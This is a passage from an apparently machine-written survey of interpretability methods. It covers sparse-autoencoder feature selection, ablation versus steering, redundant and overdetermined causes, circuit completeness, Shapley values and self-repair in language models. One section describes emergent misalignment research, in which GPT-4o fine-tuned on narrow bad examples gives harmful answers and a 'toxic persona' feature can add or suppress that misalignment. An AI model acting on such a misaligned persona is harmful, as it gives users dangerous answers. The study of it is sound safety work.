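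Ranking features one at a time may also miss the best group. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that using more of the top-ranked features eventually stopped improving steering success. The researchers also kept the top half of a selection and drew the other half at random from features ranked around and below the cut-off. Some of these mixed groups steered better than the original selection. With enough random draws, a few would do so by luck, but this doesn't affect the first finding.

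### Reading effects from the weights

Liu and Deng, whose ablations appeared earlier, chose their features from the weights alone, whereas the methods so far all need inputs. They multiplied each feature's encoder vector by the model's token embeddings to see which tokens would activate it, and its decoder vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it would promote. They called a feature semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on few tokens.

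On the output side, about 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. These percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, two thirds of the way through the model, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when they moved the thresholds. In both Gemma models, the pass rate was high in the first layers, dropped in the middle and rose again near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output-side rate rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last, while the input-side rate started very high and was negligible after the first third.

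Liu and Deng trace this difference to the embeddings. Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, while Llama uses a separate matrix for each. In Gemma, a feature that recognises "primary" and a feature that predicts "primary" can therefore look much the same in the weights. This may be why the "primary" feature in layer 8 clearly favoured certain tokens but had almost no effect.

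In 88% to 100% of pairs in the earlier ablation tests, depending on the layer, removing the semantic feature changed its top token's logit more than removing the matched comparison feature did. This is consistent with the low output scores in early layers, because a logit can change a lot without affecting what the model writes. For example, if a token has a probability of one in 100 million, raising its logit by 7 increases that probability to only about one in 90,000.

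Weights can also reveal effects that a list of tokens would miss. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder vectors by the weights of the next attention layer to see whether a feature changes which positions a given position attends to, or how much attention that position receives. A feature may matter only through its effect on attention and promote no coherent set of tokens.

A feature's effect depends on its activity as well as its weights. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) trained linear safety classifiers on SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, then altered the prompts, for example by adding irrelevant context. In this setup, each feature's contribution to the change in the classifier's score is exactly its weight times its change in activity. They selected features whose activity changed strongly and in the same direction across several versions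 of a prompt, without using the weights. On new versions, these features contributed about twice as much to the change in score as the features with the largest weights. Mei and Ma measured effects on a classifier attached to the model, so the result doesn't show which features drive the model's own answers.

### One feature, different effects

Giving each feature a single score also assumes that the feature does roughly the same thing each time it is active. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this by removing the same feature in many contexts and recording the change in all the logits each time. They compared the SAE's reconstruction without the feature to the full reconstruction, rather than the original activation, so that the difference doesn't include the SAE's error. If a feature worked like a fixed steering vector,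 its recorded changes would all point in about the same direction.

They used three SAEs, each with about 65,000 features, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The tasks were factual recall, such as completing "The city of Paris is located in the country of", and three tasks that could only be solved from the prompt, such as finding an earlier string of random words and copying the word that came after it. Depending on the SAE, they identified 2,828 to 12,900 features for factual recall and 4 to 78 for each of the prompt-based tasks.

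In all three SAEs, most features' effects didn't reduce to one direction. Features for factual recall more often had effects confined to a few directions. The effects of features for the prompt-based tasks were mostly scattered, as one would expect if a feature helps to copy whatever word is in the prompt. Suppose the right answer is a different copied word in each of 1,000 contexts, and removing such a feature lowers the right answer's logit by 2 every time. Averaged over all the contexts, the change in any one word's logit is only −0.002.

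Selection methods based on fixed tokens, like the output score, will therefore miss these features. Attribution patching can find them if it measures effects on the logit of the correct answer in each context. But Hoang and colleagues studied only layer 12 of 26, and Arad and colleagues had found low output scores in the middle layers of the same model. Consistent effects may be more common near the model's final layer, where features affect the output more directly.

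### Tests of necessity and inertness

Features tied to a single token should be the easiest to check, because the expected effect of removing one is clear. Cho and colleagues, in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, selected features whose decoder directions closely matched one token's embedding, set them to zero, and measured the token's logit. They did this at every layer in seven model-SAE combinations, 208 layers in total, and the logit fell by a statistically significant amount in 178.

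A statistically significant effect can still be small here. In a breakdown by type of token, removing a feature for a number lowered the logit by 0.52 on average, and 58% of these features changed it by more than 0.1. Features for ordinary nouns made up about half of the total, but removing one lowered the logit by only 0.06 on average, and just 13% changed it by more than 0.1. With LlamaScope, one of the three SAE families, the token also ended up within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, which means that a token ranked fifth would still be tenth or better. Cho and colleagues showed that the SAE's activation function doesn't account for the difference between families, so other parts of the training recipe are the likely cause.

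A feature can also match a known concept almost perfectly and have no effect when removed, as Bal shows in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. Bal compressed 32 artificial features into eight dimensions, and the network represented 22 of the features well. He then trained SAEs on the result and counted a feature as found if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features never switched on when the corresponding true feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE.

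Geometry can partly explain why ablating a feature may do nothing even though steering with it has a strong effect. A network short of space can store two features in opposite directions, d and −d. If the SAE learns a feature for d, its direction also matches the second feature except for its sign. But SAE features can't go below zero, so this one stays off when only the second feature is present, and ablating it then has no effect. Pushing it to a negative value moves the activation along −d and imitates the second feature. In five such pairs, Bal measured zero ablation effects but strong and specific steering effects.

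The geometric argument holds for any SAE of this type, but the percentages deserve less weight. Bal's preprint is by a single independent researcher, and most of its evidence comes from a toy network. In GPT-2 small, Bal tried 83 concepts, found matches for seven, and judged one of those inert. One in seven is compatible with a true rate of inert matches from under 1% to about 58%.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

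In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI combined a ranking that needs little compute with a causal test in a much larger model, GPT-4o. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers compared SAE features before and after such fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 whose activation changed most. They steered the original model with each of these features at a fixed strength. For the features that produced the most misalignment, they then adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.

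Adding one feature, labelled "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same two tests to open models, including Gemma 2 9B, with misaligned versions for medicine, law and security.

Ranking features by their change in activation ignores the slope, so a feature with a steep slope can rank too low if its activation rises only slightly. Taking as many as 1,000 candidates makes it less likely that such a feature is missed, and steering then measures the candidates' effects.

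Steering the feature upwards shows that it can produce misalignment. Steering it downwards in a misaligned model is better evidence that the model relies on it, but subtracting a large vector can push the feature below zero, which in Bal's opposite pairs resembles activating a different feature. Both studies also tune the steering strength to get as much misalignment as possible while limiting incoherence, so they measure what a feature can do at its most effective strength. A more direct test of reliance would be to reset the feature in the fine-tuned model to its value from before fine-tuning and see how much of the misalignment disappears.

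## What happens when several features can each do the same job?

When two active features are each enough to produce an output, ablating them one at a time makes both look unimportant, even though ablating them together would eliminate the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that experiments on one part at a time will systematically miss such causes.

Mueller argues that ablation assumes the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Hume proposed and the philosopher David Lewis made precise in 1973. Under Lewis's test, an event E depends on an event C if E happens when C does and would not have happened otherwise. Lewis thought that such dependence was enough for causation but not required for it. If a spare cause would have produced E anyway, C can cause E even though E does not depend on C.

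### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw stones at a bottle, both stones hit it at the same moment, and it breaks. If either of them hadn't thrown, the other's stone would still have broken the bottle, so by Lewis's test the breaking depends on neither throw. This is overdetermination, in which several causes are active at once and each would be enough alone.

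Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone arrives first. Only her throw breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. This is preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. The best-known cases in language models are backup attention heads, which take over a task after researchers ablate the heads that normally perform it.

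Ablation alone may not distinguish a backup from overdetermination. Suppose A contributes a = 1 to an output y, and a backup B contributes b = 1 − a, so that y = a + b = 1. Removing B changes nothing because b is already 0, and removing A raises b to 1, so y stays at 1 in both cases. In an overdetermined network with y = min(a + b, 1) and a = b = 1, removing either part also leaves y at 1. We can distinguish the two networks by measuring A's direct effect, which means removing A while holding B at its original value. The output then falls to 0 in the first network and stays at 1 in the second.

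Mueller writes that simple ablation finds the first cause in a case of preemption and misses only the backup. This is true if the backup is imperfect, but if the backup is perfect, ablation misses both. With an imperfect backup such as b = 0.7(1 − a), removing A would lower the output by 0.3.

A feature can also seem unimportant because its effects cancel. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if there had been no boulder. Mueller concludes that dependence often doesn't pass along a chain, so a feature can matter a lot to another feature without mattering to the output.

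Mueller found a case in Pythia-70M, in a circuit that Marks and colleagues had built from SAE features. The circuit contained a feature for continuing numbered lists, but none of the features that fed into it. When Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, he found its inputs, including detectors for single numbers, sequences of numbers and increasing sequences.

### Three gates

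Three small examples show what different experiments can detect. In each, features A and B both have the value 1 on the input of interest and 0 on a comparison input. The examples differ only in how the output combines A and B.

| Gate | Output with both | Drop when one is removed | Rise when one is inserted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: min(A + B, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND: max(A + B − 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
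| Sum: A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Noising, which removes a feature, therefore misses both inputs of the OR, and denoising, which inserts one, misses both inputs of the AND. Either method finds both inputs of the sum. The OR gate is the min(x, 1) unit from the earlier tests of importance, with x = A + B. Its gradient with respect to each feature is zero when both are present.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn the difference between the two methods into a quantity that researchers can measure in any network. Write Y(A, B) for the output with both features present, and put a 0 in place of a missing one. Then

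interaction = Y(A, B) − Y(A, 0) − Y(0, B) + Y(0, 0)

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

For the OR gate, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For the AND gate it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for the sum it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. In a real network, A is the part being patched and B is everything that bypasses it. A negative interaction means A contributes less when the rest of the network is working normally than when it isn't.

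### Why a faithful circuit can leave out half of an OR

A circuit is a set of parts and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the three gates to explain why searches often find an incomplete circuit, and a different one each time. They distinguish a circuit's faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the model's output on its own, from its completeness, which is whether it includes all the important routes. They test completeness by removing the circuit and measuring how much worse the model performs.

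Their example has four inputs, all present:

C = (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄)

The smallest faithful circuit contains A₁, A₂ and either A₃ or A₄, because having both A₃ and A₄ adds nothing. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the output contains A₃, A₄ and either A₁ or A₂. Most search methods select for faithfulness and small size, so they tend to drop a branch of every OR.

The branch that survives depends on details of the search. A greedy search removes connections one at a time and puts back any whose removal changes the output. If it removes A₃ first, the output doesn't change, so A₃ stays out. Removing A₄ then does change the output, so A₄ is kept. In the opposite order, the search would keep A₃. Methods that learn a mask over all connections also keep one branch, and their starting values determine which. Gradient estimates do worse because they score each connection with all the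 others in place, so both branches score near zero.

As a remedy, Chen, Yang and colleagues propose running the same search once with noising and once with denoising. They label connections that appear only with noising as AND, those that appear only with denoising as OR, and those that appear with both as a sum. They tested this on GPT-2 small with a greedy, a mask-based and a gradient-based method. The tasks were indirect object identification, agreement ("Many girls insulted" continues with "themselves") and completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

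Removing a combined circuit harmed performance on the task more than removing a circuit with the same number of connections found by noising alone. The gap was largest for the gradient method, as the theory predicts. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For circuits of 5,000 connections on the indirect object task, two runs disagreed on average on about 510 fewer connections with the mask-based method, 127 fewer with the greedy method and 15 fewer with the gradient method. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

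The sorted connections also fit what researchers already knew about this model. Connections in an OR almost always came from attention heads with the same function, such as several heads that detect a repeated pattern. Connections in an AND usually came from heads with different functions. For example, the heads that detect repeated patterns needed input both from heads that find a duplicated word and from heads that attend to the previous word.

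The numbers of gates are less informative. With the greedy method, Chen, Yang and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and sum connections. But they gave the noising and denoising circuits about the same number of connections, assuming that this aligns the two best. If two circuits are the same size, each must have as many connections that the other lacks. The match between AND and OR therefore follows from the method and isn't evidence about GPT-2.

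One of their checks is also partly circular. They removed one or two connections leading into the same part of the network, and removing one OR connection had little effect. That is almost guaranteed, because noising would have found any connection with a large effect of its own. Comparing one removal with two is a more informative test. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two connections in a sum did much more damage than removing one.

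A study that presents a single branch as the mechanism also assumes that it tested the parts on every causal route. *Position* (2026), a paper about unstated assumptions in interpretability, lists this as an assumption of activation patching and cites the original study of the indirect object task as one that did not state it. However, that study did look for alternatives by ablating whole groups of heads.

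### Patching in both directions

Mueller's main practical advice is also to combine the two directions by ablating a part when it is active, injecting it when it is not, and keeping it if either changes the behaviour. This works on all three gates. It also works on an OR with many branches, because inserting any branch alone produces the output.

A search that tests each feature by both removing it and inserting it alone can still miss features that matter. Suppose a gate needs at least two of its three inputs. If all three are present, removing one leaves two, which still activates the gate. If none are present, inserting one is not enough to activate it. Both tests therefore measure zero effect for each input, and the search discards all three.

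*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for GPT-2 small. With all but three connections set to zero, the model still picked the right name in 86.7% of indirect object prompts. In the full model, removing any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8% or more. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and removing the third as well made almost no further difference.

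These three connections, however, form a chain rather than interchangeable alternatives. They run from the input to the first MLP, from there to an attention head, and from the head to the output. Removing one link breaks the chain, so the further damage from removing a second must come through other routes.

In real networks, effects vary in size, so the interaction term is more useful than a yes-or-no test. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured it for all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, comparing 1,000 indirect object prompts with prompts in which no name appeared twice. One head that copies the right name to the output had the largest denoising effect, raising the logit difference by 2.58, but its noising effect was only 0.29, which ranked twelfth. A researcher using noising alone would greatly underestimate what this head can do.

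The negative interaction of −2.28 resembles an OR, but it doesn't show that the head is overdetermined. Later heads can respond when this one is noised, so some of the interaction may come from preemption. The interaction also doesn't identify which other heads do the same job. Four of the known backup heads also had negative interactions, as they would if they duplicated the main name-copying heads. But for three of the four, ablating the main heads changed the backup head's own effect by no more than 0.02.

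The comparison input also matters. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of three factors: how much the patched part changes between the two inputs, how much everything that bypasses it changes, and how strongly the later layers curve. When the two inputs differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With the indirect object prompts just described, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Closely matched inputs, which researchers usually prefer because they isolate a single difference, may therefore make a redundant network look as if the effects of its parts add up.

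### Ablating again, and searching through sets

Once A has been removed from an OR gate, removing B lowers the output by 1. Researchers can therefore remove the parts they have already found and test the rest again. Mueller notes that this suits preemption, where researchers may be able to see the first cause and start there. In overdetermination, no single removal has any effect, so they have no such starting point.

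The alternative is to test sets of features. With the 69 features active at a typical position in one of Braun and colleagues' standard SAEs, testing all 2,346 pairs is manageable. But those features form 2⁶⁹ possible sets, or about 6 × 10²⁰, and finding an OR with five branches by noising alone requires removing all five. Testing combinations across a whole dictionary is harder, since 46,080 features form over a billion pairs. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, and toy networks with overdetermination built in for checking whether a method finds it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead trains against many combinations of removals without testing them all.

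A small group of parts can be searched exhaustively for minimal sufficient sets. A set is sufficient if it produces the effect alone, and minimal if no smaller set inside it does. The OR gate has two such sets, {A} and {B}, while the AND gate has one, {A, B}. Listing these sets distinguishes the gates and shows how many alternatives each has. The minimal sets for the sum depend on which output counts as the effect. If an output of 1 is enough, they are the same as for the OR gate, and if the output must be 2, they are the same as for the AND gate.

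In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ran such a search on three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. He used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, he chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the intermediate step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

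Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer.

This differs from the OR gate. If overwriting either subset is enough to lose the answer "Scar", then "Scar" needs both subsets intact, which is an AND, and an ordinary intervention on either subset would detect its importance. Only the new answer, "Simba", follows the OR pattern, since overwriting either subset is enough to produce it.

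The two subsets also needn't be redundant beyond each having a large enough total effect. A subset's effect was close to a scaled sum of its neurons' separate effects, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted by more than Yavuz's threshold. Suppose twelve neurons each shift the gap between two answers by 1, and the answer changes when the total shift exceeds 4. Any five of them will then change the answer, so the group contains many pairs of non-overlapping sufficient sets, even though each neuron adds its own effect.

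If this explanation is right, separate sufficient sets should be more common when the model is less sure of its answer. Yavuz found them in 13 of the 15 cases where the original gap was under 4 logits and in 4 of the 13 where it was larger. He chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the contrast may be exaggerated. He also searched only 12 neurons in each case, selected mostly for their individual effects, and could have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

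### Shapley values

A different remedy gives each feature a share of the credit. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, is the average change when a feature joins the others, taken over every order in which they could join. If v(S) is the output with only the features in S present, and there are n features in all, then the value of feature i is

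φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Two features can be added in only two orders. In the OR gate, whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. In the AND gate, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each again gets 1/2. In the sum, each adds 1 in either order, so each gets 1.

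Shapley values avoid giving both inputs of an OR a score of zero. But they can't distinguish two features that can replace each other from two that only work together. Removing one feature has no effect in the first case and eliminates the joint effect in the second. The interaction term distinguishes these cases, but it has to be reported separately. Shapley values also obscure preemption. If B is a perfect backup for A, each gets 1/2, even though A alone produced the effect in the intact network.

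The more features can do the same job, the less credit each one gets when they share it equally. Suppose any one of ten features can produce an effect of size 1, with no further effect when several are active, while an eleventh feature adds 0.3 by itself. Each of the ten gets a credit of 0.1, so a researcher who keeps only features above 0.2 would keep the eleventh and discard all ten that can produce the larger effect.

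An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set, which takes 4,096 runs of the network for 12 features and is infeasible for 69. Researchers can instead estimate the average from random orders. A thousand orders of 69 features take nearly 70,000 runs for each input, far more than are needed to ablate every feature once.

### Strong and weak relevance

Machine learning researchers faced a version of this problem when choosing input variables for classifiers, long before they studied the insides of language models. In 1997, Ron Kohavi and George John proposed two degrees of relevance for these variables. A variable is strongly relevant if leaving it out loses information about the answer even when all the others are available. It is weakly relevant if it isn't strongly relevant but adds information to some smaller set of the others. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

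In one of their examples, five variables are each 0 or 1. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, X₅ is always the opposite of X₃, and the answer is 1 if exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is 1. X₁ is strongly relevant because no other variable can replace it. X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant because either can be worked out from the other. X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. An ideal classifier needs X₁ and either X₂ or X₄, just as a minimal faithful circuit needs one branch of each OR.

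The definition prevents the common error of treating a feature as irrelevant because removing it alone loses nothing. Jiang's network with two copies of a property, h = (y, y), has two weakly relevant features and no strongly relevant ones.

However, Kohavi and John's definitions concern the information variables carry about an answer across a dataset, not what happens when someone intervenes. Suppose A and B are always equal in the data. The OR and AND gates then give the same output on every input in the data, and both features are weakly relevant in both gates. Telling the gates apart requires an intervention that changes one feature without the other. If the data also include inputs where only A is present and inputs where only B is, both features of the OR gate become strongly relevant, and ordinary ablation on those inputs can find them.

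Mueller recommends varied data for much the same reason. He imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, both of which encourage the model to name a country. On a narrow set of questions, both neurons may always be active and so look redundant. Questions that contain only one kind of term would show that they do different jobs.

### How common is redundancy?

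In 2020, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the neurons in the language models BERT and XLNet were redundant. They also found that at least 92% could be left out when they used the models' activations for one particular task. These figures show that neurons carry a lot of overlapping information. But the network may not use all of that information, just as it may not use what a successful probe reads, so the figures don't show that it has several working routes to the same output.

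Mueller cites this work as evidence that redundancy is common, along with the fact that engineers can delete many of a network's weights with little loss of performance. But the second piece of evidence is also ambiguous, because the deleted weights may have been unused rather than redundant.

The same ambiguity affects experiments in which ablations have almost no effect. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating a single unit that tracked the difference between grammatical words and content words changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The paper describes this as "redundancy, not irrelevance" and recommends removing the feature's direction from all units at once. Ablating a block of units did more damage than the separate ablations combined, which supports the redundancy interpretation because tiny contributions that simply added together would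 not explain the extra damage.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) also reports redundancy in a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Masking attention heads didn't reduce the model's ability to predict the effects of altering a gene. But according to the paper, this ability seems to lie outside the attention patterns. If so, the masked heads may be irrelevant to the task rather than redundant.

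The strongest objection to worrying about overdetermination is that effects in neural networks usually add up. Each part adds its output to the residual stream, so two parts that push towards the same answer should each have a measurable effect, as in the sum gate. Mueller accepts that this is generally true. He also conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although examples of preemption existed.

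Whether contributions add up depends partly on the output measure. Suppose two heads each add 5 to the logit difference between the right answer and the only alternative. Removing one halves the logit difference, so each head is easy to find. But the probability of the right answer falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%, and accuracy doesn't change at all. The heads' effects add up in logits but combine as an OR in accuracy, since either head alone is enough to produce the right answer. Mueller makes the related point that researchers studying circuits start with graded effects but then keep only the parts above a threshold, which reduces each effect to a yes or no.

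Some of the evidence since 2024 supports the objection. The neurons in the *Lion King* experiment were nearly additive. Yavuz also studied 12 neurons that help Qwen3-0.6B answer multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Adding up their separate effects accounted for 99% of the variation between subsets of these neurons, and no pair interacted noticeably. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that sums contributed much more to GPT-2's output than OR or AND gates did.

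Other evidence shows that effects stop being additive for larger groups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the difference by 1.44, but they push the output towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated. Such interactions were almost absent from the artificial transformers that researchers compile from short programs to test circuit-finding methods. For 99 of 129 programs, every interaction was effectively zero. A method can therefore do well on those tests without having to deal with redundancy.

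Chen, Jin and colleagues make the boldest claim, that a single task in GPT-2 has many separate mechanisms, all active in normal operation. They searched for circuits repeatedly, penalising overlap with those already found. For the indirect object task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each circuit chose the right name every time when all other connections were set to zero. They found similar pairs for eight other tasks and subtasks, with accuracies between 91% and 100%.

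Removing either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, even though more than nine tenths of the other circuit remained. This suggests that the two circuits are not simply independent alternatives, because removing one should then leave the other working. However, the search favoured this outcome by rewarding circuits whose removal breaks the task. Either the few connections the circuits share are essential to both, or the rest of the network interferes with the remaining circuit once the other is gone.

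The circuits also share more connections than they would by chance. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections in this analysis, so two random sets of these sizes would have about 46 in common, half the observed number. Across 20 circuits of about 930 connections each, 11 connections appeared in every one, whereas essentially none would by chance. Those 11 alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time. The three-connection chain described earlier comes from this core, and when Chen, Jin and colleagues barred it from the search, they could no longer find a circuit with over 80% accuracy for the whole task. They could still find good circuits for each of the prompts' two word orders separately, and they conclude that even the core isn't indispensable.

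A circuit's success in isolation is also weak evidence that it does the same job in the intact model. The attention head in the three-connection chain normally works against the right answer, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing it raised the logit difference by 1.25. It probably succeeds in isolation because the connections that determine where it attends are missing. Without them, it would attend evenly to all positions and suppress every name in the prompt. The wrong name appears twice and the right name once, so the head would suppress the wrong name more, leaving the right one with the higher logit.

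These results still don't include a strict example of the case Mueller described as missing, in which two parts of a large model are both active on the same input and each is shown to be enough for the output without the other. The head with the 2.58 denoising effect comes close, but it belongs to a small model, and its gap may involve backups.

Mueller objects to accepting a few missed redundant causes in return for a manageable search, because the missed causes would not be a random sample. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, experiments that remove one part at a time will keep overlooking those kinds.

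## Do networks compensate when a part is removed?

When researchers remove an attention head or a whole attention layer from a language model, the right answer's logit often falls by much less than the removed part had been adding to it, because later parts change their output. Researchers call this self-repair. A backup part may start contributing to the answer, or a part that had been lowering the answer's logit may lower it less because there is less to counteract. The mechanism affects what an ablation shows about a part's importance.

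### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found an early case of compensation while studying how GPT-2 small does the indirect object task. In this task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit they found has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two "negative name mover" heads also attend to names, but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

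To check whether they had missed any heads, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. To their surprise, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%. They then measured every head's direct effect again in the damaged network. Several heads that had slightly raised the logit difference in favour of the right name now raised it strongly. The two negative name movers had lowered it before, but now one lowered it less and the other raised it.

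Wang and colleagues gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the removal, excluding heads that already had another role. They describe their cut-off as arbitrary. Four of the eight resemble name movers, two copy both names about equally, one mostly copies "John", and one attends to the second "John". The label therefore means that a head's effect grew after the removal, not that all eight heads do the same job.

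Adding the backup heads did not make the circuit complete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. They searched for the sets of heads whose removal made the two differ most, and found gaps in logit difference of up to 3.09. The intact model's logit difference was 3.56. Parts of the model outside the circuit must therefore also be able to support the answer.

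Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report a similar result for the same heads. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11%. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly sets some of a network's activity to zero. A network trained this way does better if it doesn't depend on any single part.

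### The Hydra effect

Self-repair can also occur in networks trained without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in one such network, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Dropout could still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2.

They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's contribution to the logit of the model's top answer in two ways. For the direct effect, they multiplied the layer's output by the unembedding matrix, keeping the final rescaling fixed. For the total effect, they used resample ablation with 15 other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may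 also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, after they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLPs had been lowering the top answer's logit, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and they now lowered it less.

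Compensation was most predictable when layer 23 of 32 was ablated. The size of that layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how much later layers compensated. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Only part of this response consisted of other components taking over the ablated layer's role. Attention layers accounted for more of the response when the ablated layer was early in the network. When layer 23 was ablated, almost all of the response came from later MLPs reducing the logit less than they normally do.

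It is unclear why training would make a network compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate, without testing the idea, that gradient descent occasionally breaks parts of a network during training, so the network benefits from being robust to such failures.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, while the models read ordinary text. For the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models they used a million tokens. They defined

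self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. In every model family they tested, they found partial self-repair for many heads in the later layers.

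These are averages, and the amount of repair for the same head differed greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect hardly predicted the damage. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism, and they identified two contributors to it.

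The first is layer normalisation, the step that rescales the activation by its overall size. In some Pythia models, the attention and MLP parts of a layer work side by side, so only the final normalisation comes after the last layer's heads. Removing those heads still produced self-repair. A head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the activation, so removing it usually makes the activation smaller. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

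change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other head or MLP has changed its output.

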